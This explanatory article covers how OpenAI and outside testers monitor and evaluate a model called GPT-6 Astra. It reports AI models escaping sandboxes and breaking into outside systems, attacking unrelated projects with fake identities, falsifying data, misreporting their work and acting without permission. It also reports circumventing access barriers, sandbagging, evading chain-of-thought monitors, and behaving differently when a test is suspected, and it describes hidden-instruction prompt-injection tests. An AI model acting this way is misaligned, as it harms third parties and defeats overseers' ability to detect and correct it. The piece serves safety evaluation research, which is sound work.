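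Stopping a run also doesn't undo what the model has already learned. OpenAI aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern, and the teams then had another 30 minutes to decide. A flagged rollout could contribute to updates with its full reward for up to an hour, unless a grader had caught the same behaviour. Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes those updates. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the ability to roll back among OpenAI's guidelines. IT之家 reports that developers should also be able to trace where else they used a misaligned model, for instance to generate data or grade other models.

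OpenAI has tested the system on one old incident and used it in a new one. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI replayed the record of that incident, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI had strengthened the monitors in response to this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

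The second case is better evidence. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The Tribune reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training of its most advanced models for 11 days. But one detected breach isn't enough to estimate how many the monitors miss.

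### Astra's less revealing reasoning

A check can lose value even if its developer keeps it out of the reward. OpenAI found that Astra's *monitorability*, the extent to which monitors can detect its misbehaviour, was substantially lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning contained incriminating information less often.

Astra was also better at controlling what its reasoning looked like. According to the news site Forkast, it followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had called earlier models' weakness at this reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning has more trouble hiding a plan from a monitor.

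OpenAI compared three monitors: one that saw only the reasoning, one that saw only outputs and actions, and one that saw everything. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to shorten the reasoning disproportionately, which sometimes let it evade the reasoning-only monitor. Astra could also perform below its ability without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to. These findings come largely from tests that encouraged evasion, so they are stronger evidence that Astra can evade monitors than that it tends to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text.

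Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. A monitor can see only the model's actions on such tasks, which makes it hard to tell a deliberate mistake from an accidental one.

The cause of the change is unknown. Astra's control over its reasoning rose especially during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models, and it rose together with the ability to work without reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses *looped Transformers*, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that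 the architecture doesn't explain the change in control. Because the cause is unknown, Astra's decline isn't evidence that OpenAI trained it against a monitor.

The decline makes one of OpenAI's main findings about Astra's behaviour harder to interpret. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its internal use of Codex, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue each one, and used a monitor to rate the results. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI says it judged misalignment from the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may catch a smaller share of its misbehaviour, which would also reduce the number of flags.

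The fall in detection would have to be large to explain the whole difference. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to catch Astra's cases at less than half the rate it catches GPT-5.6 Sol's (34 / 73 = 0.47). OpenAI's other tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are visible without the reasoning, so a fall that large seems less likely for the worst behaviour. It is harder to rule out for subtler cases.

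Three further tests depend on what the models did rather than on how openly they reasoned:

| Behaviour at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around an automated reviewer that has denied a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside the assigned cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% |

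OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so their results couldn't have entered the reward. It developed the third test after the Hugging Face incident and did not build training tasks to match it, although training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions elsewhere. The results are therefore some evidence that Astra's better behaviour extends beyond the situations it trained on.

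Astra's lower rate of serious flags would mean less if it behaved well because it recognized a test. In the simulated Codex tasks, its reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when tasks where either model mentioned one were excluded. But this filter works only if a model that suspects a test says so in its reasoning.

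### When a failed release test guides retraining

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the model had become worse than Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

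Here the audit served as a release gate, which by itself reveals very little about the test items. But OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further, and the tests could lose much more of their value if OpenAI uses them to guide that training.

Suppose, for illustration, that the tests pass 90% of good models, meaning those that are honest and stay within their instructions, and 20% of bad ones. If half of all retrained models are good, a model that passes has an 82% chance of being good. If the developer aims the retraining at the failed tests and bad models learn to pass 80% of the time, that chance falls to 53%, assuming half the models are still good.

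Targeted training may produce more good models, as intended. In this example, it would have to raise their share from 50% to 80% to bring confidence back to 82%. Nearly all of that confidence would then come from the belief that the training worked, and little from the tests.

Repeated attempts weaken a gate even when developers don't train the model to pass it. If each version of a bad model has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 67%. Developers who publish test results should therefore state how many earlier versions failed.

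A similar problem can arise when the same set of failures is used for both training and testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a long-running model led to failures the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, then used what it had learned to improve the model's alignment and to build new evaluations. This is a sensible response to a new danger, but the new evaluations may miss the same variants of these failures that the training misses. A developer could reserve some kinds of failure for testing, or have a separate team write new tests after retraining, as OpenAI did with the first two tests in the table.

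New tests make it harder to compare models over time, because a change in the score may come from the test rather than the model. Running the older model on the new test solves this. After updating some of its alignment evaluations in September, OpenAI also published Astra's results on the new versions.

### Tests that outsiders hold

A developer can't tune a model to an outsider's test before knowing what the test contains. The UK's AISI built a new test for Astra, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. Astra had to solve difficult cybersecurity tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of all its actions.

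An outside test revealed a weakness that OpenAI's own test had missed. Astra was given a hard cybersecurity task, and in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention internet access, it attacked outside targets. For instance, it wrote malicious code for projects unrelated to the task and created fake identities to get developers to accept the code. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's test was also a hard cybersecurity task, but with planted targets, and Astra made no attacks in it.

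Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

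Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a large improvement. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment. Keeping a test secret prevents the developer from training on it, but a model can still recognize that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

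Publishing an outsider's result also gives the developer information. OpenAI now knows that Astra is more likely to attack outside projects when its instructions don't mention the internet. OpenAI could train its next model on similar tasks without seeing AISI's test items, and that model might then pass because it had learned the scenario. To keep the test useful, AISI would have to vary the scenario as well as the items.

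Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, regularly collects new attacks through the arenas it holds. It tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its early 2026 arenas. Each attack hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeded was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later arenas can supply attacks that no developer has trained on.

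Publishing a test exposes more than publishing a score, because developers can then train on the test items, either deliberately or because the items end up in text collected from the web. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results and researchers can build on them. A model trained on these items could produce revealing reasoning on the published tasks and less revealing reasoning elsewhere. Some of OpenAI's tests use private or restricted data, which offers some protection. A developer could also compare results on the public and private parts, and a much better public score would suggest that the model had learned the published items.

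A public test can also become less informative with age, even if no one cheats. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, which it published more than a year before Astra's release, is approaching the point where errors in the test hide further progress. It now recommends HealthBench Professional, a public version for clinicians' use of AI, because gains on it have predicted gains on other held-out tests much better. OpenAI also subtracts points for long answers on both tests to offset the advantage of length.
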